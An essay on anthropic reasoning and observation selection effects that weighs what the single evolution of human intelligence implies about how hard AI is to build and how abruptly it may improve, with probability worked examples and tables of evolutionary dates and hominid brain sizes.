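# Observation selection effects and inference from the single evolution of human intelligence

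## The evolutionary arguments about AI and the problem with their evidence

For about fifty years, writers on artificial intelligence have drawn two conclusions from the evolution of human intelligence. One is that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence, since evolution produced it without foresight. The other is that machines may become capable very abruptly, since humans seem to have done so. The evidence for both conclusions is biased, because only creatures with something like human intelligence can ask how likely or sudden their own evolution was, and they will always find that it happened, however unlikely it was. This bias is an observation selection effect. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) works out how it affects the evolutionary case for AI.

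### The history in dates

Most of the history of life does not involve brains. The best marker for the beginning of life is the last universal common ancestor, the microbe from which everything alive today descends. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, dated it to about 4.2 billion years ago. They inferred a fairly complex organism with around 2,600 proteins, living among other microbes, so life must be older. Dates like this come from molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences into time, and they do not always match the geological evidence. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that some clocks date the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis to between 3.5 and 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence points to between 3.2 and 2.8 billion.

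Complex cells, which have a nucleus, took far longer to appear. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, found that their lineage split from its closest known microbial relatives about 3 billion years ago. By about 2.2 billion years ago, it had taken in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the cell's power supply. The common ancestor of all living complex cells came about 400 million years later. The table takes its range for the split between humans and chimpanzees from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, and its dates for the Earth, the octopus and the end of habitability from Shulman and Bostrom.

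| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | about 4.54 billion years ago |
| Last universal common ancestor | about 4.2 billion years ago |
| Complex cells take shape | about 3.0 to 1.7 billion years ago |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | at least 560 million years ago |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6.3 to 5.5 million years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | roughly 300,000 years ago |
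| The brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable | somewhat more than 1 billion years from now |

Everything since the human–octopus ancestor, a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, happened in roughly the last eighth of the Earth's history, and everything since the human–chimpanzee ancestor happened in roughly the last 0.13 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom treat the billion years in the final row as an upper bound, because some other event could have ended the habitable period sooner.

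### From evolution to engineering

Moravec (1978), then a roboticist at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that evolution and engineering face the same problem. Finding the best arrangement of many parts usually takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the parts are built up in stages, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. Evolution worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and people can too. Moravec concluded that nothing evolution has produced can be impossibly hard to design. He drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and machines far outdid birds within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. He added that intelligence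 had evolved independently in two distant branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs.

He also thought that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might come in the next decade. Human equivalence did not come in that decade, but the argument from evolution does not depend on the date.

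An objection came almost at once in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which survives in a Stanford file area labelled JMC, the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commenter saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. An existence proof doesn't provide a method, just as birds showed that flight was possible without teaching anyone how to build a wing. The commenter also made a point in the engineers' favour, that evolution cannot reach every possible design.

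Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce it too "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Evolution has no foresight, so beings who do should manage it faster. Chalmers saw that a critic could reply that evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck, so he suggested that both premises describe evolution as producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed that luck must then deny the first premise, which Chalmers still found plausible. The rewording makes the argument's structure clearer, but it also turns a statement about history into a claim about how likely intelligence was to evolve, which can't be inferred from the fact that it evolved alone.

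Shulman and Bostrom pulled the history and the odds apart again. In plain words, their version has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

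It follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long. Shulman and Bostrom regarded premise 1 as well established and were willing to grant premise 4. They pointed out that premise 3 needs some reason for optimism about engineers that evolution cannot supply. But too much optimism makes the argument unnecessary, because if engineers can solve problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, we don't need evolution's example to expect them to succeed.

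The selection effect casts doubt on premise 2. A more specific argument, that programmers could produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on fast enough computers, also depends on this premise. If it is false, programmers might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

Shulman and Bostrom define "hard" by contrasting two hypotheses. On Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. On Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence, a figure meant as an illustration rather than an estimate. Many possibilities lie between the two, and a planet might also fail to produce intelligence because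 of its geology or asteroids, which would be little obstacle to a programmer. But the extremes make it easy to see how a given piece of evidence bears on each hypothesis.

### From the human leap to an AI leap

The argument that AI progress could be sudden starts from the gap in ability between humans and other apes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, yet an enormous difference in ability appeared quickly by evolutionary standards. A modest, smooth change in a brain can apparently cross a threshold, so a somewhat larger AI model might cross one too. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence),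 by the research group AI Impacts, lists this among the arguments for expecting a discontinuity, a jump well above what the past trend predicts. The group's researchers were not convinced. They replied that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans are good at, and that human success may owe more to groups and language than to individual brains.

By December 2026, people can mostly judge whether human-level AI is feasible by studying the machines themselves. When Chalmers wrote, there were no broadly capable systems, and he said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued from the progress of actual systems that there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. It noted that the best language models were barely coherent in 2019 and could answer questions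 fluently by early 2023. Researchers still dispute what human origins show about how hard intelligence is to produce and how suddenly it can appear. The question of suddenness also has some practical interest, since a forecast of a jump in AI capabilities concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

### Why the evidence is biased

Suppose someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, using a net that small fish slip through. The catch doesn't show that the pond has no small fish. Nick Bostrom borrows this example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*. The bias here is an ordinary selection effect, which comes from an instrument such as the net. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because someone has to exist, in the right place, to have the evidence at all.

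The same reasoning applies to planets as to fish. Every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its home planet, whether the chance that a planet with life develops intelligence is 1 in 2 or 1 in 10^1000. Far fewer civilisations will evolve at the longer odds, but none of them can discover this from the fact that its own ancestors evolved intelligence. Bostrom adds that this holds only if the cosmos is big enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even at the longer odds. In a smaller cosmos, we would expect no observers anywhere if Hard Intelligence were true, so the existence of even one would count against it.

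The evidence has two further defects, which are easy to confuse with this bias. One is that it is a single case. Bostrom's thought experiment of a telepath who polls every civilisation in the cosmos shows that this defect is distinct from the bias. Every civilisation replies that intelligence evolved on its planet. The sample is enormous, but the telepath learns nothing about the odds of intelligence evolving unless the number of replies and the number of planets are also known. A space probe sent to one randomly chosen planet would return a report free of the bias, but one planet is weak evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

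The other defect is that close rivals are missing. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but that may not mean it is hard to evolve. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and Shulman and Bostrom count all the other hominids, humanity's extinct relatives, among the victims. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from reaching it or surviving beside it, which they call preemption, then a civilisation should expect to find itself alone even on a planet where intelligence evolves easily. The loss of the intermediate species also affects the argument about suddenness, because it makes the step from ape to human look larger than any step evolution took.

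### How much a fact can move the odds

Bayes' rule puts numbers on these differences. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, it can be written as:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The left side is the odds of A against B after considering the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the odds before considering it. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

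Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, the sonar that bats use. Suppose two hypotheses initially seem equally probable: echolocation exists on every planet with comparable observers, or on 1 in 100 of them. Earth has echolocation, which was certain on the first hypothesis and had a probability of 1 in 100 on the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, and the odds go from even to 100 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, a probability of about 99 per cent. The inference works because humans do not need echolocating ancestors, so they would have been here to make the observation whether or not bats had evolved.

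If the random probe found intelligence, the likelihood ratio between a chance of 1 in 2 and a chance of 1 in 10^1000 would be 5 × 10^999, which would effectively rule out Hard Intelligence. The ratio between a chance of 9 in 10 and a chance of 1 in 10 would be only 9, so much uncertainty about the rate would remain.

Unlike the probe, human beings looking into their own past are certain to find intelligence there on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that seemed to support premise 2 does not change the odds. Other facts still can, and Shulman and Bostrom look to the timing of particular developments and to abilities that evolved outside the human line, because the existence of observers does not guarantee either.

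Some philosophers deny that the ratio is 1. They hold that the fact to be explained is that intelligence evolved on this planet in particular, and that this is more probable if intelligence is common. Bostrom thinks they have misdescribed the evidence. The two leading principles for reasoning about one's own existence, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, also give conflicting answers.

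## What our own existence shows about the odds

How much we can learn about the odds of intelligence from human existence depends on what we take the evidence to be, and the answers can differ widely. Suppose a cosmos has 1,000 planets, and two hypotheses about it start out equally probable. If intelligence is easy, it arises on each planet with probability 0.5, and we should expect about 500 civilisations. If it is hard, the probability is 0.001, and we should expect one. You belong to a civilisation on one of these planets and know nothing about the others.

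The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the existence of life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved in its own past, whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1.

With only 1,000 planets, however, hard intelligence may well arise nowhere, so the existence of anyone at all is mild evidence that it is easy. To see how mild, we need the probability of at least one success in N independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability p:

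P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, this is almost exactly 1. With p = 0.001, it is 0.632. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.632, or about 1.6.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives a far larger ratio. Under SIA, you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. If all civilisations are about the same size, there should be 500 times as many such observers if intelligence evolves easily as if it doesn't, so the ratio is 500.

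| Rule | Weight for "easy" | Weight for "hard" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "easy", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| At least one observer somewhere | 1 | 0.632 | 1.6 | 61% |
| SIA | 500 | 1 | 500 | 99.8% |

In a larger cosmos, the at-least-one rule soon gives nearly the same ratio as Carter's reading. If intelligence is hard to evolve, the chance that it arises on none of 10,000 planets is only about 1 in 22,000, so both rules give a ratio of almost exactly 1. SIA still gives 500, because adding planets multiplies both expected numbers equally. For anyone who thinks the cosmos is this large, the serious choice is between 1 and 500.

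### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the principles behind these numbers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and you are in one of the rooms. Later you learn that your room number is ten or lower. How probable is heads before and after you learn this?

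The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, here everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads has a probability of 1/2, since everyone is in a room whichever way the coin fell. If the coin fell heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it fell tails, you had only 10 chances in 1,000. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of heads and raises its probability to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

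If you also accept SIA, you should think tails 100 times more probable than heads before you learn the number, because tails creates 100 times as many people in your position. Learning the number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2.

So each approach gives even odds at one stage and lopsided odds at the other, and it isn't obvious which is more cautious. In this literature, "SIA" usually means SSA and SIA together. To apply the two together, you work out how probable each possible world is on ordinary evidence, multiply that by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from yours, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

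SSA gives Carter's intuition a formal basis. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard.

### Why SIA almost rules out Hard Intelligence

For Shulman and Bostrom's two hypotheses, the SIA factor favors Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000, because if Non-hard Intelligence were true, there would be roughly that many times more observers like us. Practically no biological evidence could outweigh this factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

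The case for SIA is most appealing in examples that involve a lottery. In the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines a radio show that tosses a coin and then phones one number from the directory on heads, or 100 numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails becomes 100 times more probable than heads. But the people who got no call still exist and could notice that their phones stayed silent, whereas nobody could notice their own failure to exist. Unlike Carter's reading, SIA treats existing like getting the call.

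The Sleeping Beauty problem has no equivalent of the silent phones. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake. Others say 1/3, which agrees with SIA. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In one of them, Beauty can take a bet at each waking that wins her $2 on tails and loses her $3 on heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she should expect to lose 50 cents each time and refuse. Yet if she always accepts, she makes $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents. This argument may be less decisive than it looks, because a Beauty who believes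 1/2 could also accept the bet, reasoning that her choice counts twice if the coin landed tails.

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Cosmologists have two equally plausible theories, one on which the universe has about ten trillion intelligent species and one on which it has about ten. Before anyone runs an experiment, a philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. When an experiment then seems to refute that theory, the philosopher decides that someone botched or faked the result, since the chance of that is greater than one in a trillion. Critics think that nobody should be able to settle cosmology this way. The problem is worse with infinities, because under SIA anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

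Shulman calls the resulting case for easily evolved intelligence "almost an a priori argument", because under SIA it overwhelms most starting beliefs almost regardless of the data. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the evolutionary record to judge whether Hard Intelligence is true.

### The empty sky and the simulation argument

Anyone who applies SIA must also account for the fact that we see no other civilisations. If intelligence were common, someone might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or at least have become visible. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever barriers prevent this the "Great Filter". A follower of SIA will prefer barriers that come after the evolution of intelligence. If interstellar travel is impossible, or if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they spread, observers like us could be common even though we see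 no others. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even someone who initially gives such explanations a probability of 0.1 per cent will come to prefer them to the idea that intelligence is extremely rare.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) faces the same conflict between the crowded universe that SIA favours and the silence we observe, and treats it as tacit support for its own model, in which a destructive artificial "infection" suppresses observers. It grants that other mechanisms would work as well. Either way, the silence does not restore support for Hard Intelligence, and mostly makes the prospects of civilisations like ours look worse. In a related argument, Katja Grace concluded in 2010 that the Great Filter combined with SIA should lower our expectation of AI powerful enough for interstellar travel, because such AI might be expected to get past the filter's barriers.

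The simulation argument complicates this reasoning. If simulated brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could run far more simulated people with experiences like ours than ever evolved on planets. SIA can then turn even a small initial suspicion that we are in a simulation into near-certainty. It most favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources for computing. Beyond that point, easier evolution adds hardly any observers. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nowhere near as rare as Hard Intelligence implies. They add that the simulation hypothesis and SIA together also directly support the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make huge simulated populations easier to produce.

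### Which class you belong to

SSA avoids these extreme conclusions, but it needs a reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on the choice. In God's Coin Toss, a class of everyone gave odds of 100 to 1, but a class of only those people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms leaves the odds even.

The likelihood ratio in the example of the 1,000 planets also depends on the reference class. A class of evolved intelligent beings gives Carter's ratio of 1. Now suppose the class includes all animals, every planet has the same very large number of them, and intelligent beings are a tiny minority wherever they exist. The share of the class that is intelligent is then about 500 times greater if intelligence is easy than if it is hard. Finding yourself among the intelligent is therefore evidence that intelligence is easy, with a likelihood ratio of about 500. Shulman uses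 a class of planets with civilisations and presents it as one choice among several.

Excluding worms from the reference class because they can't wonder which class they belong to is a decision about how to reason, and no fact about worms or planets makes it correct. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class does not. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, similarly objects that reference classes correspond to nothing physically real.

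Adding the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the self-sampling assumption (SSA) removes the dependence on the reference class. SSA divides the number of observers with exactly your evidence by the number in the class, and SIA multiplies by the number in the class, so the size of the class cancels. Neal proves this for any class broad enough to include everyone who could have had your evidence.

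He also tests the rules by imagining other observers alongside us. His example concerns a theory about where in the galaxy Earth-like planets can form, but the method also works on the 1,000 planets. Suppose that a dozen beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whether or not intelligence arises on its planet. The ones in our Sun discover us and we exchange all our data. To them, Earth is just their star's planet, so finding intelligence on it favours easy intelligence by 500 to 1. If we use SSA with a reference class of only planet-dwellers, our ratio stays at about 1 to 1, so we disagree with them by a factor of 500 despite having identical information. With SIA, both groups get 500 to 1.

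SSA can restore the agreement if both parties put planet-dwellers and star-beings into a single class. But then the star-beings, before observing anything, must strongly believe that intelligence on planets is rare, because otherwise they would probably have found themselves living on a planet. Neal finds this reasoning implausible. He concludes that SIA's preference for more observers may be well justified when two theories differ in how densely observers occur, though he draws no conclusion about theories that differ in the size of the universe. Theories about how easily intelligence evolves differ in density, so if Neal is right, the Presumptuous Philosopher is a weaker objection to SIA here than in cosmology. A defender of SSA who accepts the star-beings' strange starting belief need not agree.

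### Whitmire's old-evidence objection

One can reach 500 without counting observers. In *Abiogenesis*, Whitmire (2022) argues that Carter made an elementary mistake with probabilities. The paper is about abiogenesis, the origin of life from chemistry, but the argument has the same form for intelligence.

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a puzzle. Once we know that something has happened, we can assign it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, but then it can't support any of them. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times, and we want to know whether it is fair or two-headed. If we set both likelihoods to 1, we learn nothing from the tosses, which is plainly wrong. We should instead use the probabilities from before the tosses, which are 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. Starting from even odds, the probability that the coin is fair then falls to 1/9. Whitmire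 thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way, using the probability it had before it arose. If this planet's chance of developing intelligence was 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under the other, the likelihood ratio is 500.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) applies this to life. The time life typically needs to begin depends mainly on chemistry, and the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Whitmire sees no reason why two such unrelated times should be similar, so one is probably much longer than the other. Radioactive half-lives are similarly unrelated to the length of a year, and only 38 of about 3,000 fall within a factor of ten of it. If life typically begins quickly compared with the habitable window, its chance of arising on a given planet is close to 1. If it typically needs much longer than the window, Whitmire puts the chance below 1 in 10. The likelihood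 ratio is then more than 10, which raises a starting probability of 0.5 that life begins easily to above 0.91. The 2022 paper reached near-certainty by treating these chances as starting probabilities for the hypotheses, an error the 2025 paper corrects.

Whitmire is right that knowing a result doesn't make its likelihood 1, but Carter's likelihoods are 1 because of how the evidence reached us, not because of that mistake. Imagine that 1,000 people each toss a coin three times, and that either all the coins are fair or all have two heads. If you choose one person before the tosses and she gets three heads, you have good evidence for two-headed coins. If the organiser instead waits until after the tosses and introduces you to someone who got three heads, you have learned almost nothing, because the organiser could have found such a person with either kind of coin. We can work out the likelihoods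 in both cases before anyone tosses a coin, and they differ because of when and how the person is chosen.

To get 500, we have to go back to a time before intelligence arose, with the Earth already picked out. The Earth may have been a typical Earth-like planet at that time, as Whitmire writes, but we single it out because we live on it, and we could not have lived on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve. The objection works only if the Earth was in effect chosen in advance, which Carter denies.

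Whitmire considers a person's own conception the closest analogy to the real case. Suppose that couples who use no contraception have a 0.85 chance of conceiving in a year, and couples who use it have a 0.01 chance. If your parents were equally likely to belong to either group, your existence makes it about 99 per cent probable that they used none. That sounds right, but SSA gives the same answer, because in a population with equal numbers of both kinds of couple, about 99 per cent of the children come from couples who used no contraception. The evolution of intelligence differs from this case because it is either easy on every planet or hard on every planet, whereas both kinds of couple exist in the same population.

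Whitmire's later version of the analogy is closer, because the unknown there is whether conception is easy for humans in general. But everyone who exists will find that their parents conceived, whether it is easy or hard. The ordinary knowledge that made the first version convincing therefore no longer helps, and the original dispute remains unresolved. Whitmire also notes, correctly, that our existence refutes the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. But no human could have observed anything if that hypothesis were true, and Carter's argument compares hypotheses on which observers do exist. None of this shows that 500 is wrong. That figure can be derived from SIA, which Whitmire mentions as possible further support and describes as controversial.

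### A lower limit on the number of civilisations

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) builds on Whitmire's argument. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations now sending detectable signals by multiplying the number of suitable stars or planets by a chain of fractions. Baak and Snoek count humanity among those civilisations and look for the smallest expected number, n, that is compatible with our existence. With many planets and a small chance on each, the probability of at least one civilisation is 1 − e^(−n). This drops to 5 per cent when n is 0.051, so they exclude anything lower with 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies to the observable universe, and scaling it down by the number of stars gives 8 × 10^−13 for our galaxy.

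Baak and Snoek's formula is the at-least-one rule. They first write the probability as 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the exponential is the usual approximation. In the 1,000-planet example, their formula gives a ratio of 1.6, while Whitmire's argument gives 500. They present their result as conditional on the old-evidence premise, which they acknowledge is disputed, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Someone who rejects Whitmire's argument can still agree that hypotheses are less plausible if they make it unlikely that anyone exists anywhere.

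The word "anywhere" causes a difficulty, though. Baak and Snoek argue that the limit should not come from our galaxy alone, because civilisations could have arisen elsewhere. The same argument applies to the observable universe, the region around us whose light has had time to reach us, if space continues beyond it. If the whole cosmos held a million regions of that size, the rule would limit only the total, and the expected number of civilisations in each region could be as low as about 5 × 10^−8. Choosing our own region in advance as the place where a civilisation had to arise repeats, on a larger scale, the mistake of choosing the Earth.

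The main results also depend on that choice. Baak and Snoek took a set of estimates by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord and removed everything below the limit. The share of estimates with fewer than one expected civilisation in the observable universe then fell from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Given that we exist, even an expected number of exactly one implies only a 42 per cent chance that there is at least one other civilisation. At the limit, the chance is only 2.5 per cent.

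A bigger cosmos can also satisfy the at-least-one rule, even if intelligence is hard to evolve, because a large N compensates for a small p. If the 2 × 10^22 or so stars of the observable universe were all there is, the rule would be enough to reject Hard Intelligence. With something like 10^1000 planets, it would have almost no effect. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, uses this trade-off to argue that if life is extremely rare, its existence favours theories on which many physical histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Baxter makes the conclusion conditional on treating our existence as evidence at all, which a strict reader of Carter would refuse to do.

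### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal's own proposal, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), replaces both SSA and SIA and needs no reference class. You condition on everything you know, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists somewhere in the universe. You leave out the "indexical" information that this person is you.

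Let ε be the tiny probability that a given civilisation contains someone with exactly your memories. The probability that such a person exists somewhere is

1 − (1 − pε)^N ≈ Npε

and in the example the likelihood ratio is 500. FNC is the at-least-one rule applied to a much more detailed fact. It is quite likely that somebody exists even if intelligence is hard. It is very unlikely that somebody with exactly your memories exists on either hypothesis, but it is 500 times less unlikely if intelligence is easy.

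Neal supports conditioning on everything you know about yourself with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, each number equally probable at first. Every participant tosses a coin three times and records the results, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some participant having recorded that sequence, 20 participants are about seven times as probable as one. That ratio can't be right, because you were bound to record some sequence, and which one should make no difference. If you also condition on everything else you know about yourself, 20 participants are 20 times as probable as one. An ordinary calculation of your chance of being a participant gives the same figure.

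FNC has trouble in very large universes. Once a universe is big enough that it almost certainly contains someone with your exact memories, adding more observers makes no difference. Neal estimates that this would take a universe about 10^30,000,000,000 times larger than the part we can observe, and he mostly confines his argument to smaller ones. Tomasik also finds that the method works well in small finite cases but has difficulty in a large enough multiverse. A post titled *Anthropics* objects that FNC is inconsistent over time. If there are an unknown number of identical copies of you, all with the same memories, the existence of someone with those memories is no evidence about how many copies there are. When their experiences later diverge at random, any particular set of memories becomes more probable the more copies there are. You can therefore predict, before the experiences diverge,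 that you will favour a larger number afterwards, whatever you see.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject FNC because they consider it as presumptuous as SIA. They start from a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises at a suitable site, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. Someone who then applied FNC would be 99.9 per cent sure that this chance is above 1 in 1,000, even if she had spent her life in a cell and knew only that she existed.

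Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), adds a second piece of evidence. Alice exists, and she is also the one selected from everyone who exists. If there are M observers, the probability that one of them is Alice is about εM, where ε is now the tiny chance that any given observer has all her characteristics. The probability that a random selection picks her is 1/M. The product is ε whenever M is at least 1, and zero when nobody exists. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

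ε × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

so FIC leads back to the at-least-one rule, and to 1.6. Alice's existence counts against values of p well below 1/N and says little about anything higher.

Nobody drew Alice from a population. Brewer and colleagues reply that the uniform probabilities only express ignorance, just as we can give three closed doors equal chances of hiding a prize without believing that anyone chose between them at random. *Antropocentric Bias*, however, argues that this whole style of reasoning fails to connect with the selection effects statisticians ordinarily study.

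Brewer and colleagues also claim that the choice of reference class doesn't matter, provided that the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice is born in Wales, knows nothing about populations, and considers any split between Wales and the United States equally likely. Her birthplace raises the probability that Wales is the larger of the two from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class is enlarged to the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood becomes the Welsh share of that larger population, which is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. The larger class keeps the evidence about Wales within Britain and only adds evidence about another proportion. The method fails if the class is too small. When Alice is its only member, the 1/M disappears and FIC turns back into FNC.

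This works for shares of a population, but it doesn't seem to work for the 1,000 planets. Brewer and colleagues use a class of conscious observers there, and think changing the class is unlikely to affect the result. But they also say that a reference class doesn't have to involve consciousness, and that the same reasoning could apply to rocks. If the class includes all the animals on all the planets, as before, its size is almost the same whether intelligence is easy or hard. The 1/M then no longer cancels the number of intelligent beings, so the likelihood is proportional to p and the ratio is 500 again.

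The larger class answers a question about the share of animals that are intelligent. In this example p fixes that share, so they would be wrong to reply that this is a different question. Their own proviso also seems to favour the larger class, since estimating the proportion of living planets that develop intelligence requires a class that includes the planets where it never did. FIC gives 1.6 only if we first exclude the other animals.

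## Extinct relatives, missing rivals and the apparent gap between apes and humans

Palaeoanthropologists have named about twenty species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and all but one have died out. Comparing humans only with living species leaves out these extinct relatives. It can make the step from ape to human look very hard or very sudden, because no other living species comes close to human intelligence.

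In *Gaps in the Mind*, Dawkins (1993) used gulls to show how extinction creates gaps between species. In Britain the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull look different and never interbreed. But according to Dawkins, anyone who followed the herring gulls west through North America and Siberia would see them gradually turn into lesser black-backed gulls, with neighbouring populations interbreeding all the way round. Biologists call this a ring species. Liebers and colleagues (2004) concluded from genetic evidence that the gulls do not form such a ring, but Dawkins's argument does not depend on them. Any two related species are connected through a shared ancestor by a chain of parents and children, and ring species are unusual only because the intermediates are still alive.

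Dawkins then imagined a human chain in which you stand on the coast of Somalia holding your mother's hand, she holds her mother's, and so on inland, with a yard for each person. The line reaches the ancestor we share with chimpanzees in under 300 miles. With her other hand, that ancestor holds a second daughter, whose descendants form a line back to the coast that ends in a living chimpanzee. No daughter in either line differs from her mother more than daughters usually do. Dawkins was writing about ethics, and he thought it absurd that our moral rules should depend on the accident that the intermediates are dead. The palaeontologist Nick Longrich draws the conclusion relevant to intelligence, that the sharp boundary between humans and animals is an artefact of extinction.

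### The species in between

The brain volumes in this table, except those for Denisovans and *Homo naledi*, come from *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023). All dates are approximate.

| Relative | When it lived | Brain (cm³) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 368 | makes simple tools |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 446 | walked upright, may have used stone tools |
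| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years ago | 624 | made sharp stone flakes |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | 991 | made handaxes, spread from Africa to Java |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 236,000 years ago | 465 to 610 | may have buried its dead |
| Denisovans | 200,000 to 50,000 years ago, perhaps later | 1,420 in one skull | butchered wild sheep on the Tibetan Plateau |
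| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,404 | hunted large animals, made fire and glue |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,349 | |

Among the living species in the table, brain volume increases by a factor of 3.7 from chimpanzee to human. With the extinct species included and all species ordered by brain size, the largest increase between neighbours is a factor of 1.6, from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

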